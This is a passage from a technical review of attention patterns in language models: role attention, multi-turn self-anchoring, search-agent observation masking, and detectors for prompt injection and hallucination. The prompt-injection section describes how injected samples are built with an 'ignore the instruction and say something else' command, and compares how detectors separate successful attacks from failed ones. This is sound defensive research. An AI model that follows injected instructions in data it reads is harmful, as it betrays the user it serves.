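On the hidden-sentence test, steering recovered 31% of the gap between template and plain text in the smaller model and 45% in the larger one. The gains were small in absolute terms, and the researchers tuned the steering strength for each model on this same test. QuAC scores hardly changed, and DROP scores fell slightly. Wang and colleagues conclude that steering can help with simple retrieval but may impair other abilities, and they acknowledge that the attention shift may not fully explain the bias.

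They got larger improvements by using attention to the user's text to pick out training examples. They suspected that models learn to neglect this text when trained on examples they can answer from memory. To score each training response, they took the head in a middle layer that attended most to the user's tokens and averaged its attention mass on those tokens over the response. Only 10% to 23% of the instructions in three public datasets scored above 0.6. The researchers added a special token to those instructions during training, then added the same token to every question during testing.

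With one dataset, the method raised Llama-2-7B's recall of the hidden sentence from 0.34 to 0.70, but lowered its rating for general chat quality from 6.49 to 5.74. The paper says the method consistently outperformed ordinary training on the three simpler tests. Its table shows improvements in 23 of 27 comparisons, two ties at a perfect score and two small losses. The attention score therefore seems useful for finding examples that depend on the user's text. But the marked examples may also differ in style, and the researchers warn that the special token may pick up those differences.

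### The user's evidence and the model's own assumptions

Chatbots can also go wrong by relying on what they said earlier. Lin and colleagues study this with problems that a user reveals piece by piece. In one example, the user asks how many laps Ben has finished, then says he planned to swim 30 laps a day for 10 days, and finally adds that he had to stop after 3 days. The correct answer is 90, but a model that has already replied "300" may keep giving that answer.

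Qwen3-8B solved 90.2% of 103 maths problems when it was given each full problem at once. When the problems were split into pieces that arrived one at a time, with the model replying in between, it solved 65.9%. It solved 87.4% when the same pieces arrived in the same order in a single message, so the order of the pieces explains little of the loss. The model's own replies are the most obvious possible cause.

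Lin and colleagues compared the original model with two prompting methods and a training method called CCOPD. They used their Self-Anchor Attention Ratio, the log-ratio of attention to user evidence and assistant commitments, such as premature answers and unsupported guesses. CCOPD trains the model, which receives the problem piece by piece in a conversation, to match the predictions of a frozen copy of itself that sees the full problem. The last column assumes natural logarithms.

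| Method | Accuracy (%) | Ratio | Attention per evidence token relative to a commitment token |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 65.9 | 1.45 | 4.3 times |
| Check whether information is missing before each reply | 67.0 | 1.64 | 5.2 times |
| Summarise the goal before each reply | 72.8 | 1.83 | 6.2 times |
| CCOPD training | 82.5 | 2.49 | 12.1 times |

Accuracy rises with the ratio, but four data points are only weak evidence of a relationship. The methods also change what the model writes along the way, so the commitments being compared differ. For instance, telling the model to wait for missing information should reduce premature answers.

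The original model often went wrong even though it gave each evidence token about four times as much attention as each commitment token. A wrong assumption may therefore need only a modest share of the attention to do damage, which makes it hard to say what ratio would be safe.

### Removing the assumptions

In the first of two tests of the earlier commitments' effect, Lin and colleagues masked the commitments in 537 conversations and measured how the model's preference shifted between the correct answer and its own earlier wrong answer. In the 324 conversations where the model had initially rated its wrong answer at least as likely as the correct one, masking moved the difference in log-probability towards the correct answer by 0.861 on average. In the other 213, where the model already preferred the correct answer, the shift was only 0.005.

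The paper describes this effect as selective. Some of the selectivity may come from how the researchers divided the examples, because unusually low starting scores tend to rise after any disturbance and high ones tend to fall. The average shift over all 537 conversations was about 0.52, which doesn't depend on that division and is good evidence that the commitments pull the model towards its earlier mistakes.

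The second test replaced every earlier reply with neutral phrases such as "Received" and "Noted", cut to the same number of tokens as the original. The user's messages stayed the same. The model then wrote a new final answer, and its accuracy rose from 65.9% to 80.6%, closing about two-thirds of the gap to the single-message version. Because the lengths matched, the gain can't come from shortening the conversation.

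Both tests show that the content of earlier replies influences the answer, but not that the ratio measures the strength of that influence. Lin and colleagues call the ratio a descriptive probe, not a causal explanation.

They also point out that the ratio confounds role with relevance. In their conversations, the user provides all the necessary facts and the assistant makes the commitments. A higher ratio could mean that the model favors user messages over its own because of their role, or just that it attends to the relevant facts wherever they are. Separating these possibilities would require putting some of the necessary facts in the assistant's messages.

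One of their experiments partly addresses this. The user asked the model to make up a number and later to add it to the answer. The number appeared only in the assistant's reply. The CCOPD model scored 82.5% both with and without this extra step, so it had not simply learned to ignore its own text. The researchers don't report the attention ratio for this test, which would have shown whether the model attends more to the assistant's text when it needs that text to answer.

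### What search agents attend to

An agent's context also includes every search it runs and every web page it opens. Zhang and colleagues examined attention in three agents answering questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a research benchmark with a fixed collection of documents. The agents used Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with 150 runs for each model. The researchers assigned tokens to five roles: system, user, reasoning, tool call and observation.

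Reasoning got about twice as much attention as observations, despite being much shorter. The remaining 21% or so went to the system prompt, the user's question, tool calls and the current step. Observations from the most recent turn got about 10% of the attention, those from the turn before it got 1.7%, and those from each older turn got around 0.7%. The researchers conclude that the agents had largely stopped reading old observations.

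That may be too strong. About 35% of the attention to observations, or roughly 9% of all attention, went to observations outside the most recent tenth of turns. The figures were also measured at the first token of each reasoning step, before the agent has identified the information it needs. It may attend to an old page later in the step to check a particular fact. The figures cover only the softmax layers, which are one in four layers in these models.

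### Hiding old observations

If agents have stopped using old observations, hiding them should do little harm and might help by removing distractions. Zhang and colleagues kept the five most recent observations and replaced older ones with a placeholder that recorded which tool the agent had called. The agent's reasoning stayed visible, and it could reopen any page. They tried this with a wider range of models and several search systems, including BM25, which matches keywords, and AgentIR, which also uses the agent's reasoning to find relevant documents.

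| Model and search system | Benchmark | Accuracy without masking (%) | With masking (%) | Change (points) | Extra tool calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, BM25 | BrowseComp-Plus | 23.6 | 29.9 | +6.3 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, AgentIR | BrowseComp-Plus | 54.9 | 63.0 | +8.1 | 20.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, AgentIR | BrowseComp-Plus | 62.9 | 74.6 | +11.7 | 53.5 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, AgentIR | BrowseComp-Plus | 72.5 | 76.2 | +3.7 | 21.4 |
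| GPT-OSS-120B, AgentIR | BrowseComp-Plus | 79.4 | 79.5 | +0.1 | 68.7 |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch, AgentIR | BrowseComp-Plus | 80.7 | 79.6 | −1.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, live web | GAIA | 72.8 | 68.0 | −4.8 | 0.0 |

Masking helped most when a good search system found the right documents but the model still often failed to answer correctly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such models have trouble separating useful evidence from noise. With a weak search system, masking has less useful evidence to uncover. The strongest models can already filter their own context, so masking mainly risks removing something they need.

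The overall pattern is plausible, but some details are uncertain. The paper describes the gain under BM25 as nearly the same for every model, yet Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gained only 2.7 points, compared with 6.2 to 6.6 for the other three. The largest loss, on GAIA, amounts to five questions out of 103 and could easily be chance, especially since the models sampled their answers at random.

Masking old observations barely changed GPT-OSS-120B's average score on BrowseComp-Plus, because it corrected about as many answers as it made wrong. For Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, it corrected about three answers for every one it made wrong. Old observations therefore affected both models' answers on some questions.

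The extra tool calls also make it harder to conclude that the agents had stopped using old observations. On BrowseComp-Plus, masking added 20 to 92 tool calls per question. On questions that agents answered correctly without masking but incorrectly with it, the masked agents used many more tokens and turns as they searched again and reopened pages. This suggests that they had been using some of what the researchers hid. Masking may also have raised accuracy partly by making agents search more, as well as by removing distractions. Giving unmasked agents the same number of extra searches would help separate these effects.

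The attention measurements are not enough to determine why masking helps some models and not others. Zhang and colleagues note that, of the three agents whose attention they measured, the 9B agent attended most to its reasoning and gained the most. But those agents differ in both model and search system. The researchers did not measure attention in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which gained the most overall, or in the two models whose accuracy fell.

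### Where the four studies agree

All four studies found that models distribute attention very unevenly between roles and that the distribution changes with the structure of the conversation. In each study, an intervention based on this finding improved behaviour in at least some settings. None shows that the measured total accounts for the whole problem.

Only some role totals show models favouring their own text. Search agents gave more attention to their reasoning than to observations, and chat templates moved attention from the user's tokens to the assistant's. But Qwen3-8B attended several times more densely to the user's evidence than to its own commitments. These results are compatible because the Qwen3-8B comparison measures attention per token and counts only selected parts of the assistant's text.

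Changing the text generally had larger effects than changing the attention weights. Neutral replies raised accuracy by 14.7 points and masking old observations raised it by up to 11.7, while steering improved recall of the hidden sentence by less than two points. The tasks and models are too different for a fair comparison, but a plausible reason for the gap is that steering changed only one head per layer, so the other heads could still use the original text, whereas replacing the text removes the information for every head.

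The two 2024 studies drew their main attention results or interventions from Llama-2 models, while the 2026 studies used Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6. The 2026 studies measured different things, so they don't show whether attention to the system prompt still falls between replies in current models, or whether chat templates still move attention away from the user. To replicate the first result properly, researchers would need to measure drift and attention in the same model, across all its heads, and compare the decline in attention with the decline expected if attention were spread evenly over the growing text.

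## Detecting prompt injection and hallucination from role totals

Role totals can help detect problems even if nobody knows exactly why they change, as long as they change reliably when something goes wrong. Researchers have used them to detect prompt injection and hallucination. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in data the model reads, such as an email or a web page, so that the model follows them instead of the user's request. In a hallucination, the model states something false or unsupported, sometimes when its input contains the correct facts. Most of the detectors are based on the same hunch, that attention moves away from the text the model should rely on.

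### How Attention Tracker works

Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, noticed that when Llama3-8B read an injected instruction, some heads moved their attention from the original instruction to the injected one. They call this the distraction effect. It was stronger for the types of attack that succeeded more often. Their detector works as follows:

1. Ask GPT-4 for 30 random sentences, and pair them with a trusted instruction to say a certain word.
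2. Make an injected copy of each sentence by adding a command to ignore the instruction and say something else.
3. In every head, measure the attention mass on the trusted instruction, reading only the row of the last prompt token.
4. Keep the heads that clearly separate normal from injected inputs.
5. For a new input, average the attention mass on the instruction over those heads. This average is the focus score.
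6. Flag the input if its focus score falls below a threshold.

In step 4, let $\mu_N$ and $\sigma_N$ be the mean and standard deviation of a head's attention mass on normal inputs, and $\mu_A$ and $\sigma_A$ the same for injected ones. The method keeps the head if

$$\mu_N - 4\sigma_N > \mu_A + 4\sigma_A$$

Suppose a head gives the instruction an average of 0.60 of its attention on normal inputs and 0.20 on injected ones. If both standard deviations are 0.04, the normal mean minus four standard deviations is 0.44 and the injected mean plus four is 0.36, so the method keeps the head. If both are 0.06, the two values become 0.36 and 0.44, and the method drops the head. In Llama3-8B, this rule kept only 0.3% of the heads, or about three.

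The paper defines the focus score as a plain attention mass, but Kawasaki and Lee (2026) point out in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* that the released code divides this mass by the combined mass on the instruction and the data. If the system prompt in the ten-token row is the instruction and the user's text is the data, the mass is 0.06 and the ratio is 0.20. Like other ratios between roles, this one doesn't depend on how much attention goes to a sink outside both groups.

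Hung and colleagues reported their results as AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless input. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On one benchmark, Attention Tracker scored 1.00 with four models and 0.99 with a fifth. On another, deepset, it scored between 0.97 and 0.99. The inputs were short, and the models had only 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Choosing the right heads mattered a lot, since averaging over every head in Llama3-8B instead of only the chosen ones lowered the deepset score from 0.99 to 0.82.

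Adding an injection also lengthens the data, which would lower the instruction's share of attention even if the model attended evenly to every token. Hung and colleagues varied the length of the data given to Llama3-8B and found that the focus score fell only slightly, so length probably explains little of the result for short inputs.

### Attacks that worked and attacks that failed

In October 2026, two re-evaluations tested Attention Tracker under harder conditions. Gupta and Tembey compared it with four other methods that use a model's internal signals, on 2,000 injected and 1,000 harmless inputs in the same format. Attention Tracker's selection procedure picked 19 heads in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 12 in Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. The 19 heads are about 12% of the Qwen model's 160 softmax-attention heads, a far larger share than in Llama3-8B.

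Gupta and Tembey counted an attack as successful only if another AI model judged that the response materially followed the injected instruction. 800 attacks succeeded on Qwen and 569 on Gemma. The table shows how well each method separated successful attacks from harmless inputs, and failed attacks from the same harmless inputs.

| Method | What it measures | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
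|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | Attention on the trusted task relative to the untrusted text | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | Internal signs that an agent has encountered an injection | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role Confusion | How closely the untrusted text resembles system text inside the model | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| PIShield | Internal signs that the prompt contains an injection | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
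| J-Lens | Attack-related concepts inside the model | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |

Attention Tracker detected successful attacks best on both models. It was much weaker on failed attacks, which lowered its overall scores to 0.794 on Qwen and 0.707 on Gemma. The exposure probe had the best overall score on Qwen (0.836), and PIShield had the best on Gemma (0.935).

Gupta and Tembey suggest that the methods detect different things. The model may easily recognize a blatant injection and therefore refuse it, which would give PIShield a strong signal when the attack fails. To follow an injection, the model has to use information from the untrusted text, which is close to what Attention Tracker measures. They also cite *BASIS* (2026), in which a detector that perfectly identified whether injections were present scored only 0.707 at predicting which ones would succeed.

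This explanation is plausible, but successful attacks may also differ from failed ones in wording, length or type. The researchers replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions that succeeded, and the text they added was similar across attacks. These strengthened versions make up 41% of the successful attacks on Gemma but only 7% on Qwen. Since Attention Tracker's advantage on successful attacks is about the same on both models, the added text probably isn't the main reason for it.

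The best method therefore depends on the purpose. An operator who wants to stop an agent from following a hidden command may prefer Attention Tracker. For finding every web page that contains such a command, PIShield did best on Gemma and the exposure probe did best on Qwen. PIShield was no better overall than Attention Tracker on Qwen.

### Injections in an agent's tool output

The other re-evaluation, by Kawasaki and Lee, tested a stronger claim from the original paper, that heads chosen once on synthetic sentences work on any kind of data. They used the same five models, after fixing a bug that had misplaced the boundary between instruction and data in some of them. They tested on deepset and three benchmarks with agents or tools. AgentDojo simulates an agent working in bank and chat accounts, InjecAgent covers a range of user-facing tools, and LLMail-Inject contains attacks on an email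 assistant.

They also developed an alternative, AttnDA, which replaces the average over a few heads with a linear classifier over all of them. It multiplies each head's focus score by a weight and adds up the results. Ignoring a small term that stabilizes the calculation, the weight is

$$w = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_N}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_N^2}$$

where the means and standard deviations now refer to the focus ratio. Suppose a head's focus falls from 0.60 to 0.40 under attack, with a variance of 0.01 in each case. Its weight is −10. A head whose focus rises from 0.30 to 0.35, with variances of 0.0025, gets a weight of +10. A small but consistent rise can therefore count as much as a larger, noisier fall. Attention Tracker would ignore both heads.

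The table shows AUROC averaged over the five models. "Synthetic" means the researchers fitted the detector to the synthetic sentences, and "same benchmark" means they fitted it to separate examples from the benchmark they tested it on.

| Benchmark | Attention Tracker, synthetic | AttnDA, synthetic | Attention Tracker, same benchmark | AttnDA, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
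| LLMail-Inject | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

The original result held up on deepset, and performance on the email attacks was still fairly good. On AgentDojo, Attention Tracker was close to chance on average, but results varied widely between models, from 0.39 for Qwen2 to 0.83 for Gemma 2. In the example Kawasaki and Lee plot, from Llama3-8B, the AgentDojo inputs were much longer than those in deepset, and the focus scores of attacks and harmless inputs largely overlapped. They suspect that the length and structure of tool output are responsible, but their comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two.

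AttnDA's score of 0.94 suggests that attention contains a usable signal on AgentDojo, but a different one from the signal Attention Tracker measures. In Qwen2-1.5B, 42% of heads gave the trusted instruction a larger share of attention under attack, and Attention Tracker discards all such heads. On deepset and LLMail-Inject, nearly every head gave it a smaller share, as expected. The weights AttnDA learned on AgentDojo also had almost nothing in common with those it learned elsewhere, with a cosine similarity of 0.06 to 0.17.

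AttnDA's poor transfer to AgentDojo is therefore unsurprising. It scored only 0.62 to 0.65 there when Kawasaki and Lee trained it on one of the other benchmarks. Over all 12 combinations of different training and test benchmarks, it averaged 0.79, compared with 0.75 for Attention Tracker and 0.58 for a classifier that used the model's internal vectors directly. Even so, the attention-based detectors needed examples from the setting where they would be used.

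These results don't directly test whether a threshold transfers, because AUROC only measures ranking. Attention Tracker could rank attacks well on two benchmarks and still need a different threshold for each. On AgentDojo, the ranking was so poor for most models that no threshold would have worked well.

The AgentDojo results come from only 51 examples in total, and AttnDA has to fit a weight for each of Qwen2-1.5B's 336 heads. Its score of 0.94 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.84 to 1.00, which doesn't include the uncertainty from the small training set. The scores also combine successful and failed attacks. Attention Tracker is weaker on failed attacks, so splitting the results by outcome could show whether this explains part of its poor performance.

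### The Lookback Lens

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, used a similar ratio to detect statements that the text given to the model doesn't support, for example in a summary of a news article. They suspected that a model makes such errors when it attends too little to the given text and too much to what it has just written. For each head and each generated token, they computed the lookback ratio:

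$$\mathrm{LR} = \frac{\bar{A}(\text{context})}{\bar{A}(\text{context}) + \bar{A}(\text{new})}$$

Here $\bar{A}$ is the attention density, "context" is the text given to the model, and "new" is the text it has generated so far. An even spread of attention gives exactly 0.5, whatever the lengths of the two texts.

But the formula doesn't remove the effect of a sink. In the ten-token row, the context is the first token, the system prompt and the user's text, with an average weight of 0.1125. The assistant's two tokens average 0.05, so the lookback ratio is 0.69. Leaving out the first token lowers the ratio to 0.46, and the head then appears to give more weight per token to the new text.

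The Lookback Lens is a logistic regression classifier that learns a weight for each attention head's lookback ratio and converts the weighted sum into a probability that a passage is supported. Chuang and colleagues trained it on about 3,700 summaries and answers from LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. GPT-4o marked the unsupported parts, and its judgments agreed with human ones in 97% of a small sample. They compared the Lookback Lens with a classifier that used the model's internal vectors from layer 28, on both summarization and question answering.

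| Classifier input | Marked passages, same task | Marked passages, other task | Eight-token windows, same task | Eight-token windows, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratios | 0.89–0.91 | 0.82–0.85 | 0.85–0.87 | 0.66 |
| Internal vectors | 0.83–0.91 | 0.84–0.85 | 0.95–0.97 | 0.58–0.59 |

Testing on windows is more realistic, because nobody knows in advance where an error begins and ends. In this test, the internal vectors worked better on the task the classifier was trained on, while the lookback ratios transferred better to the other task. But an AUROC of 0.66 is still too low for the detector to be reliable on a new task.

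Many heads had positive learned weights, so more attention to the context from those heads predicted a supported statement, but others had negative weights. Classifiers that used only positive or only negative heads did worse than classifiers that used the heads with the largest weights of either sign. Chuang and colleagues suggest that the negative heads may help the model stay consistent with what it has already written. A negative weight could also be a statistical correction for closely related heads. Either way, a single total for attention to the context would miss much of the information the classifier uses.

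### Moving a detector to another model

The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. If you swap two heads along with all their learned matrices, the model's output doesn't change. So if a classifier relies on head 13 in layer 30 of one model, the head in that position in another model may have a completely different function.

Chuang and colleagues dealt with this by running the same texts through a 7B and a 13B Llama 2 model, then using linear regression to estimate the smaller model's lookback ratios from the larger one's. On marked passages in question answering, the classifier trained on the 7B model scored 0.81 when applied to the 13B model, compared with 0.93 for a classifier trained on the 13B model.

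Transfer between less similar models is much harder. In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) compared the lookback ratios of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B for the same hallucinated token. Both models have 32 layers of 32 heads, but the correlation between heads in the same place was only 0.04. They then repeatedly trained detectors on five models and tested them on a sixth. The Lookback Lens averaged 0.515, and matching up the heads first raised this to 0.571. The probabilities the models assigned to their own tokens did slightly better, at 0.598.

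The paper's own detector, LEMON, is a neural network whose output doesn't depend on the order of the heads in a layer. Its better version averaged 0.694 with token probabilities as an extra input and 0.656 without them. Attention patterns therefore seem to contain some information about hallucinations common to different models, although a detector with these scores would still make many mistakes.

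Bar-Shalom and colleagues also tested a simple attention average on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model produce content it would normally refuse. They averaged the attention from the last prompt token to each instruction token over all heads and layers, and used the result to predict which jailbreaks would succeed. The mean score was 0.585, and individual models ranged from 0.47 to 0.68. LEMON scored 0.650. The simple average needs no training data, but it probably loses much of the signal that Attention Tracker gets from selecting a few heads, because it combines them all.

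### Sink scores as a warning sign

*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) measures how strongly attention concentrates on a few tokens, regardless of their roles. A token's sink score is the average attention it receives from itself and every later token. In the matrix for "The cat was hungry", the scores are 0.65 for "The", 0.35 for "cat", 0.08 for "was" and 0.20 for "hungry".

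Their method, SinkProbe, sorts the scores in each head and keeps the highest few. If it kept two, this head would contribute 0.65 and 0.35, with no record of which tokens they came from. A logistic regression classifier then uses the kept scores from all heads to predict whether the answer is wrong. The highest score nearly always belonged to a token in the prompt, but the lower a score ranked, the more often it came from the answer.

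SinkProbe had the best score in 23 of 28 combinations of four models and seven datasets of questions and maths problems, and its AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.90. In 21 of the 23 wins, it beat the next-best method by less than 2%, which was often within the variation between test runs. The Lookback Lens, one of the methods it beat, scored from 0.74 to 0.88. Another competitor's features are sink scores minus each token's attention to itself, so the methods' similar performance is unsurprising.

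Most sinks have short value vectors and add little to a head's output. Binkowski and colleagues argue that SinkProbe relies mainly on the exceptions, sinks with long value vectors that can dominate the output. In Llama3.2-3B, the length of the attention output differed most between wrong and correct answers in the middle layers, where the classifier's weights were also largest. Other layers did not follow this pattern, and the researchers caution that the association doesn't establish a cause.

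Answer length may also affect the classifier's results, because a longer text lowers the first token's score even if attention is spread evenly. If wrong answers tend to be longer, the classifier could be detecting length as well as concentration. The effect may be small, since real sinks receive far more attention than an even spread would give them, but a classifier given only the answer's length would be a useful comparison.

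### Prediction is not explanation

An attention summary can predict a failure that the attention itself did not cause. Suppose a model's early layers represent an injected command as the current task, and later heads attend to the command as a result. Attention Tracker would detect the attack, but moving those heads' attention back to the trusted instruction might not stop it.

Using a detector to improve a model's answers also doesn't show that low attention to the context causes bad ones. Chuang and colleagues had LLaMA-2-7B-Chat generate eight possible continuations at a time and kept the one the Lookback Lens rated highest, which raised the share of correct summaries from 49.0% to 58.6%. This procedure selects text without changing the attention weights, so the gain shows only that the Lookback Lens can recognize better continuations. A classifier that used only the text raised the share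 to 59.0%, although it had far more training data.

The later results also cast doubt on the original explanation for why the Lookback Lens works. In tests by Binkowski and colleagues, it scored 0.81 to 0.87 on TriviaQA, where the model answers factual questions from memory and has only the question and surrounding prompt, with no article or document to neglect. The ratio may partly reflect something more general, such as the question's difficulty or the answer's wording.

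Attention can also affect a model's output and still be a poor detector. An instruction to reply in French affects every reply, but attention to it may be the same whether or not the reply is accurate. A low AUROC therefore doesn't show that the attention is unimportant to the model's behaviour.

To test whether the distraction effect causes attacks to succeed, researchers could restore attention to the trusted instruction in the selected heads and see whether the model returns to its task. They would also need to make the same change in randomly chosen heads, in case any disturbance of that size disrupts the attack. Binkowski and colleagues propose a similar experiment for hallucinations, in which researchers would disable heads or change how sinks form, then check whether the model makes fewer errors without getting worse at its tasks.

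## Reading repetition from diagonals

Researchers can group attention by distance instead of by role, measuring, for instance, how much each token attends to the token just before it or to the one 25 places back. This helps reveal repetition. When a text repeats itself, some heads attend back to the earlier copy, always over the same distance, so their weights form a line parallel to the main diagonal of the attention matrix.

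### Offset diagonals

An offset diagonal consists of the entries in which each token attends to the token a fixed number of places back. For a text of $N$ tokens and an offset of $\delta$, its average is

$$D_\delta = \frac{1}{N-\delta}\sum_{i=\delta+1}^{N} A_{i,\,i-\delta}$$

The sum starts at $\delta+1$ because earlier tokens have no token $\delta$ places back. In the matrix for "The cat was hungry", the entries at offset 1 are 0.73, 0.24 and 0.07, so their average is 0.35.

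Three types of head produce different diagonals on the sequence A B C D A B C D, which repeats with a period of 4. A previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one. A duplicate-token head attends to an earlier copy of the current token. An induction head attends to the token that followed that earlier copy. The table lists where each head attends in the second half of the sequence.

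| Attending token | Previous-token head | Induction head | Duplicate-token head |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (position 5) | D (position 4) | B (position 2) | A (position 1) |
| B (position 6) | A (position 5) | C (position 3) | B (position 2) |
| C (position 7) | B (position 6) | D (position 4) | C (position 3) |
| D (position 8) | C (position 7) | A (position 5) | D (position 4) |
| **Offset** | **1** | **3** | **4** |

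The induction head's column lists B, C, D, A, the token that comes next at each point if the pattern continues. For any period $P$, duplicate-token heads attend along the diagonal at offset $P$, and induction heads attend along the one at $P-1$. If the text repeats more than twice, further diagonals appear at $2P$ and $2P-1$, $3P$ and $3P-1$, and so on, and a head may divide its attention among them.

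It's better to average over only the rows after the first copy. The diagonal at offset 3 also includes the fourth token's attention to the first, before anything has repeated. If that entry is zero, an ideal induction head averages 0.8 over the whole diagonal and 1.0 over those later rows. If the first token is an attention sink, the entry may be large for reasons unrelated to repetition.

Very short periods don't distinguish induction heads from previous-token heads. In A B A B, the period is 2, so the induction diagonal is at offset 1, the same as the previous-token diagonal. Tests for induction heads therefore use much longer periods.

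### How two heads copy together

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how a previous-token head and an induction head work together to continue a repeated sequence. For A B C D A, the steps are:

1. In an early layer, the previous-token head copies information about each token into the position after it. Position 2 now holds the token B and a record that A came before it.
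2. In a later layer, the induction head at position 5 has a query that matches positions preceded by A. The key at position 2 fits, so the head attends there.
3. The head copies information about B from position 2, which makes the model more likely to predict B.

An induction head can't do this alone because its score for two positions depends only on the vectors at those positions. Without the first step, the vector at position 2 would not show that A came before it, so standard one-layer models don't form induction heads. Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by mixing each key with the key of the position before it, which makes the first step unnecessary. One-layer models then became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, an improvement that ordinary one-layer models never showed.

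In a replication published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested how much of the two heads' function the diagonals capture by replacing each head's attention with an idealised pattern in two-layer attention-only models. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss difference caused by removing the head. For the induction head, attending only to the first token and to exact induction targets recovered about 65%. Extending that pattern to also match on the last two tokens recovered another 10%.

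### The prefix-matching score

The standard test for induction heads measures attention on repeated random tokens. Olsson and colleagues generate 25 random tokens, repeat them four times and put a start-of-sequence token in front. The prefix-matching score is a head's average attention, over ten such sequences, to the positions an induction head should attend to. Random tokens are useful because the earlier copy is the only information for predicting what comes next. On ordinary text, a head could score well just by attending to words that plausibly fit.

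Without the start-of-sequence token, some heads that match prefixes on real text get unusually low scores on the test, possibly because they rely on that token as a sink.

Papers word the score differently, and the wording determines which diagonal the score measures. Here are three possible targets for the second B in A B C D A B C D:

| Target | Position | Offset here | Offset for period $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|
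| The token after the earlier copy | 3 (C) | 3 | $P-1$ |
| The earlier copy itself | 2 (B) | 4 | $P$ |
| The token before the earlier copy | 1 (A) | 5 | $P+1$ |

Only the first target identifies induction heads. The second identifies duplicate-token heads, and an ideal induction head would score zero on the second and third.

All three offsets appear in published descriptions. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, compute the score from the tokens that followed earlier copies, so they measure offset $P-1$. But their introduction describes prefix matching as finding whether and where a token has appeared before, which on its own suggests offset $P$. Olsson and colleagues' instructions for the test, taken literally, describe the tokens before the earlier copies, at offset $P+1$. Their definition has a similar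 problem, which a correction in September 2022 seems to have introduced. However, they also say that the head attends to the token that should come next, so they almost certainly meant $P-1$. An artificial matrix with ones at offset $P-1$ and zeros elsewhere should score 1, which provides an easy check for any implementation.

The score also depends on how it combines the targets from several earlier copies. In the test with four copies of 25 tokens, each token has one target in the second copy, two in the third and three in the fourth, for a total of 150 target entries in 75 rows. The weights in each row sum to at most 1, so even a perfect head can't average more than 0.5 per entry. Adding up the weights on the targets in each row before averaging raises the maximum to 1.

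### How many heads match prefixes

Crosbie and Shutova used four copies of 50 random tokens and averaged over five sequences. In Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 heads, about 3% scored 0.3 or higher, and some reached 0.98. A score of 0.98 is only possible if they summed the attention on all targets in each row or counted one target per row. With summing, evenly spread attention would score about 0.016, and 0.3 is roughly 19 times that.

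The high-scoring heads were spread over many layers. Olsson and colleagues found that where induction heads form depends on a model's size. In small models without feed-forward parts, they formed in the last layer. In models with 24 or 40 layers, most formed in the first half of the layers.

In both studies, scores formed a continuum, so the number of "induction heads" depends on the cut-off. A high score doesn't show that a head promotes repetition, because the attention matrix doesn't show what the head copies. Olsson and colleagues therefore also require an induction head to raise the probability of the token it attends to. In their models with more than 16 layers, a few heads had high prefix-matching scores, and therefore strong diagonals, but lowered that probability, making repetition less likely.

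### Removing the heads

Researchers can test whether these heads matter by removing (ablating) them. Olsson and colleagues did this in small models without feed-forward layers, where almost all of the improvement in prediction between the 50th and 500th tokens seemed to come from induction heads. They did not run this test on their larger models.

Crosbie and Shutova tested larger models on pattern recognition. In one task, a four-letter string gets the label "Foo" if it alternates between two letters, as in X H X H, and "Bar" if it is random. The model sees several labelled examples and must label a new string. In two other letter tasks, the model must spot strings that end with the same letter three times, such as V D D D, or strings that are symmetric around a central letter, such as X B V B X. The remaining tasks use pairs of words, such as a fruit followed by an animal, with two or four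 possible labels.

The researchers ranked heads by their prefix-matching scores and replaced the output of the top 1% with its average on ordinary text. This affected about 10 heads in Llama-3-8B and 23 in InternLM2-20B. As a control, they did the same to random heads in the same layers. In a third condition, they left the top heads in place but blocked their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. The table shows accuracy in percent, with 10 examples for the two-label tasks and 20 for the four-label task.

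| Model | Task | No change | Top heads removed | Only their pattern blocked | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Alternating letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 65.3 | 85.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | Mirrored letters | 80.4 | 53.0 | 56.5 | 74.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | Word pairs, two labels | 99.4 | 96.2 | 97.3 | 99.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | Word pairs, four labels | 78.3 | 55.2 | 59.8 | 76.5 |
| InternLM2-20B | Alternating letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 72.1 | 86.9 |
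| InternLM2-20B | Mirrored letters | 75.3 | 60.1 | 58.5 | 74.3 |
| InternLM2-20B | Word pairs, two labels | 95.6 | 90.0 | 88.2 | 94.6 |
| InternLM2-20B | Word pairs, four labels | 77.3 | 67.9 | 65.4 | 76.8 |

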